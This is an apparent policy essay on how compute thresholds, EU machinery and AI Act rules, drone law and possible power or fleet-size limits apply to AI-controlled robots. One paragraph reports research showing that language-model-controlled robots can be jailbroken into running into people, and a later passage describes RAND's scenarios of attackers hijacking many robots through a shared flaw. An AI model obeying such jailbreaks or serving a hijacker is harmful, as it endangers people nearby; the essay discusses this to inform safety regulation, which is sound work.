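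Under the one-third rule, most companies that adapt a model for robots also don't become providers of a new model. Training specifically for robots added about a fifth to the compute that GR00T-N1.5 inherited. If all the inherited compute had come from one model by another company, NVIDIA would not have become the provider of a new one, because a fifth is less than a third. The threshold in the American state laws is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5, so nobody has to decide whether its movements count as general output. Even GEN-1.5, which might conceivably have reached 10²⁵ FLOP, would have needed about 12,000 H100 chips over its eight months of training to reach 10²⁶.

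In the last case, a frontier model processes the camera images and selects each step, and a small policy moves the limbs. The laws cover the frontier model whether or not it controls a robot. A robot maker that only sends requests to the model trains nothing and has no duties under the thresholds. If the maker fine-tuned a model with systemic risk and didn't know how much compute the original training used, it would become a provider only after using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning. That is about 33 times the largest amount Epoch AI found for robot-specific training.

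Regulating the model that directs a robot can still prevent some physical harm. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots controlled by language models can be jailbroken as those models can, meaning that a user can write prompts that get the model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers have shown that attackers could use jailbreaking to make a robot run into people. A developer could find such weaknesses when it evaluates the model. Illinois would also require the developer to report, within 72 hours, a loss of control over a frontier model that injured even one person. The law would not require a report if a robot with an ordinary walking policy caused the same injury.

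### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler would not regard most of these omissions as errors, because they see compute thresholds as a way to identify general-purpose models that might cause society-wide harm, so that regulators and developers can examine them more closely. They argue that most requirements for AI shouldn't depend on compute. In their view, rules about particular uses should depend on the use, and liability and criminal law should apply to a harmful act whatever model was involved.

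Compute-threshold laws use compute as a crude measure of risk because it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and with the same method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, 10²³ would cost $70,000, and a walking controller trained with 2 × 10¹⁷ would cost 14 cents. A threshold low enough to cover that controller would also cover models a student could train on a gaming computer.

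In principle, a law could set a separate, lower threshold for robots. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that it made sense. They would want to know whether risk rises predictably with compute in the field, and whether the threshold would cover a manageable number of developers. A threshold low enough to cover walking controllers would cover far too many developers. A threshold for large models that handle objects might cover a manageable number, since few companies train them. But there is very little evidence on whether risk from robots rises predictably with compute, because only one of the 327 papers that Sartor and Thompson reviewed varied compute.

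The defence is convincing for walking controllers and drones, but less so for robot foundation models. These are general-purpose in the ordinary sense. GEN-1.5, for example, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. The main obstacle to covering them in the EU is that the list of outputs omits physical action. The Commission chose language, images and video because they allow flexible content for many distinct tasks, and movement does too. Adding physical action to the list would add little burden now, since few robot models exceed 10²³ FLOP, and it would settle whether the rules cover such models before one reaches 10²⁵.

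If thresholds are only a filter for general-purpose models, preventing physical harm by robots without such models is left entirely to other laws. Heim and Koessler say those laws only partially address the risks of low-compute models.

### Laws about machines

The EU's product-safety rules do not depend on compute. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. It also lists specific high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

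In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) changed how the AI Act applies to robots by moving machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Until the machinery rules have their own technical standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

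The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's remaining high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. No robot has to meet the new AI requirements yet, and most industrial and household robots won't have to for another 20 months. Ordinary machine safety rules apply in the meantime. They cover matters such as materials, emergency stops and the danger of getting trapped in a machine, so they would also apply to a robot with pumps and no processor.

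Whether a learned controller counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for automation, convenience or better performance if safety isn't involved, but includes any system whose failure would endanger people. A vacuum cleaner's mapping program would probably be excluded. A heavy humanoid's balance controller should be included, because the robot could fall on someone. Even then, the controller would be high-risk only if the machinery rules required an outside assessment of that kind of robot. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying such systems in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

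The Machinery Regulation suits narrow robots best. Perlo and colleagues quote its rule that a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can define both for an arm that unloads boxes, but it is hard to see how it could for a household robot that learns new chores from its owner. Compute thresholds have the opposite weakness, since they leave out narrow robots.

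Drones fall under aviation law. Perlo and colleagues explain that every drone in the EU must have a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. Pilots of autonomous drones must pass theory and practical tests, but national authorities often accept the pilots' own declarations that a flight poses little danger. In the United States, drones must broadcast their identity and location, but it isn't clear which agency would be responsible for other robots.

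Autonomous weapons remain almost entirely outside these rules. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A drone-control policy that costs cents to train could therefore go into a weapon without having to meet any international rule specific to autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war would still apply.

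### What these laws miss

Perlo and colleagues find three main gaps in the rules on physical safety. First, no adequate certification exists for robots that move freely among people. Today's consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locking mechanisms, and expecting them to evaluate a robot's judgement would be unrealistic. Second, there are few reliable tests of what robots can do and how safely they do it, and no law requires developers to use them. Third, the rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times, but doesn't make clear whether correcting it means stopping it, overriding it or sending it a new model.

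A manufacturer that keeps safety data for a year satisfies both the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires a year, and its AI Act, which requires at least six months. This weakens Perlo and colleagues' complaint that the two laws give contradictory instructions on records. The 2026 amendments should also remove much of the overlap between the laws, which they called confusing. The amendments don't fill the larger gaps, because requirements for testing are of little use until somebody has developed good tests.

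A robot can also become more dangerous after passing its tests. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AI as capable as a person. An attacker who found a flaw common to many robots could take control of them all. The paper's scenarios range from intimidating one person at home to a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

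Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely these scenarios are. With today's robot models, a hijacked humanoid would be a clumsy attacker. But the bodies can already do more when a person controls them remotely, so a better controller could make them much more useful or dangerous. A regulator who judged such a robot by the compute behind its original controller would underestimate what it might do later.

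The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" covers part of this problem. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An update from the manufacturer that turned a warehouse robot into a carer for the elderly would probably qualify. But hackers would not seek a new assessment, so preventing hijacking depends on security and on limiting what the body can do.

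Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and that designers give them no more speed, strength or onboard computing than their job requires. Limiting onboard computing would help least, because robots can use models that run elsewhere, as π0.7 does. Vermeer and colleagues would also restrict wireless reception to authorised sources, but a robot that depends on a remote model needs an open channel to it, which an attacker might take over.

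They admit that such limits have drawbacks. The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and a country that banned those abilities could lose business to competitors. Bans would also be hard to enforce. A company could follow the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might be unable to keep up with the number of robots.

### Other ways to decide which robots need scrutiny

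Regulators could instead base their rules on what a robot can do in tests. Tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and they would catch a capable robot whose body or methods had kept its compute low. But Heim and Koessler point out that evaluators can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, that developers can choose flattering tests, and that nobody can run the tests before the model exists. Robots also require expensive physical trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours without one. That would take nearly three and a half years with one robot running nonstop, or about 12 days with a hundred. The tester might have to start again after a new hand or a major update.

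A limit on physical power would be much easier to check. An inspector can measure a robot's weight, top speed and grip force before anyone buys it. A 50 kg humanoid running as fast as Tien Kung Ultra did over 100 metres carries about 3,300 joules of kinetic energy, while a 4 kg vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2. If the motors and gears set the limit, new software can't raise it, which also addresses part of RAND's worry.

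Limiting robots' power would make them less useful, since a robot too weak to hurt a patient may also be too weak to lift one. The limit would also apply to many machines without AI, though machinery law already covers these. And it would miss robots that don't need much power to do harm, such as a light drone carrying explosives.

The number of robots in use matters because a small risk per robot adds up. Suppose a model of robot injures someone once every million hours of operation, and each robot works 20 hours a day. A hundred of them would cause an injury about every 16 months, while a million would cause about 7,300 a year. The million robots would also share any flaw that an attacker discovered. Heim and Koessler cite as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A similar threshold for robots would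 require a register of sales. It would also take effect only after the robots were already in people's homes, and it would not cover very dangerous robots that existed in small numbers.

These measures would work better in combination than alone. Heim and Koessler's principle is to use a simple measure to decide which models need more demanding tests. For robots, that simple measure could be physical power, and the number in use could determine how closely a regulator monitors them after sale. The compute thresholds would still apply to any frontier model that controls a robot. A weak robot that could open a gas tap would still pass the power check, and only a test of its abilities would reveal the danger.
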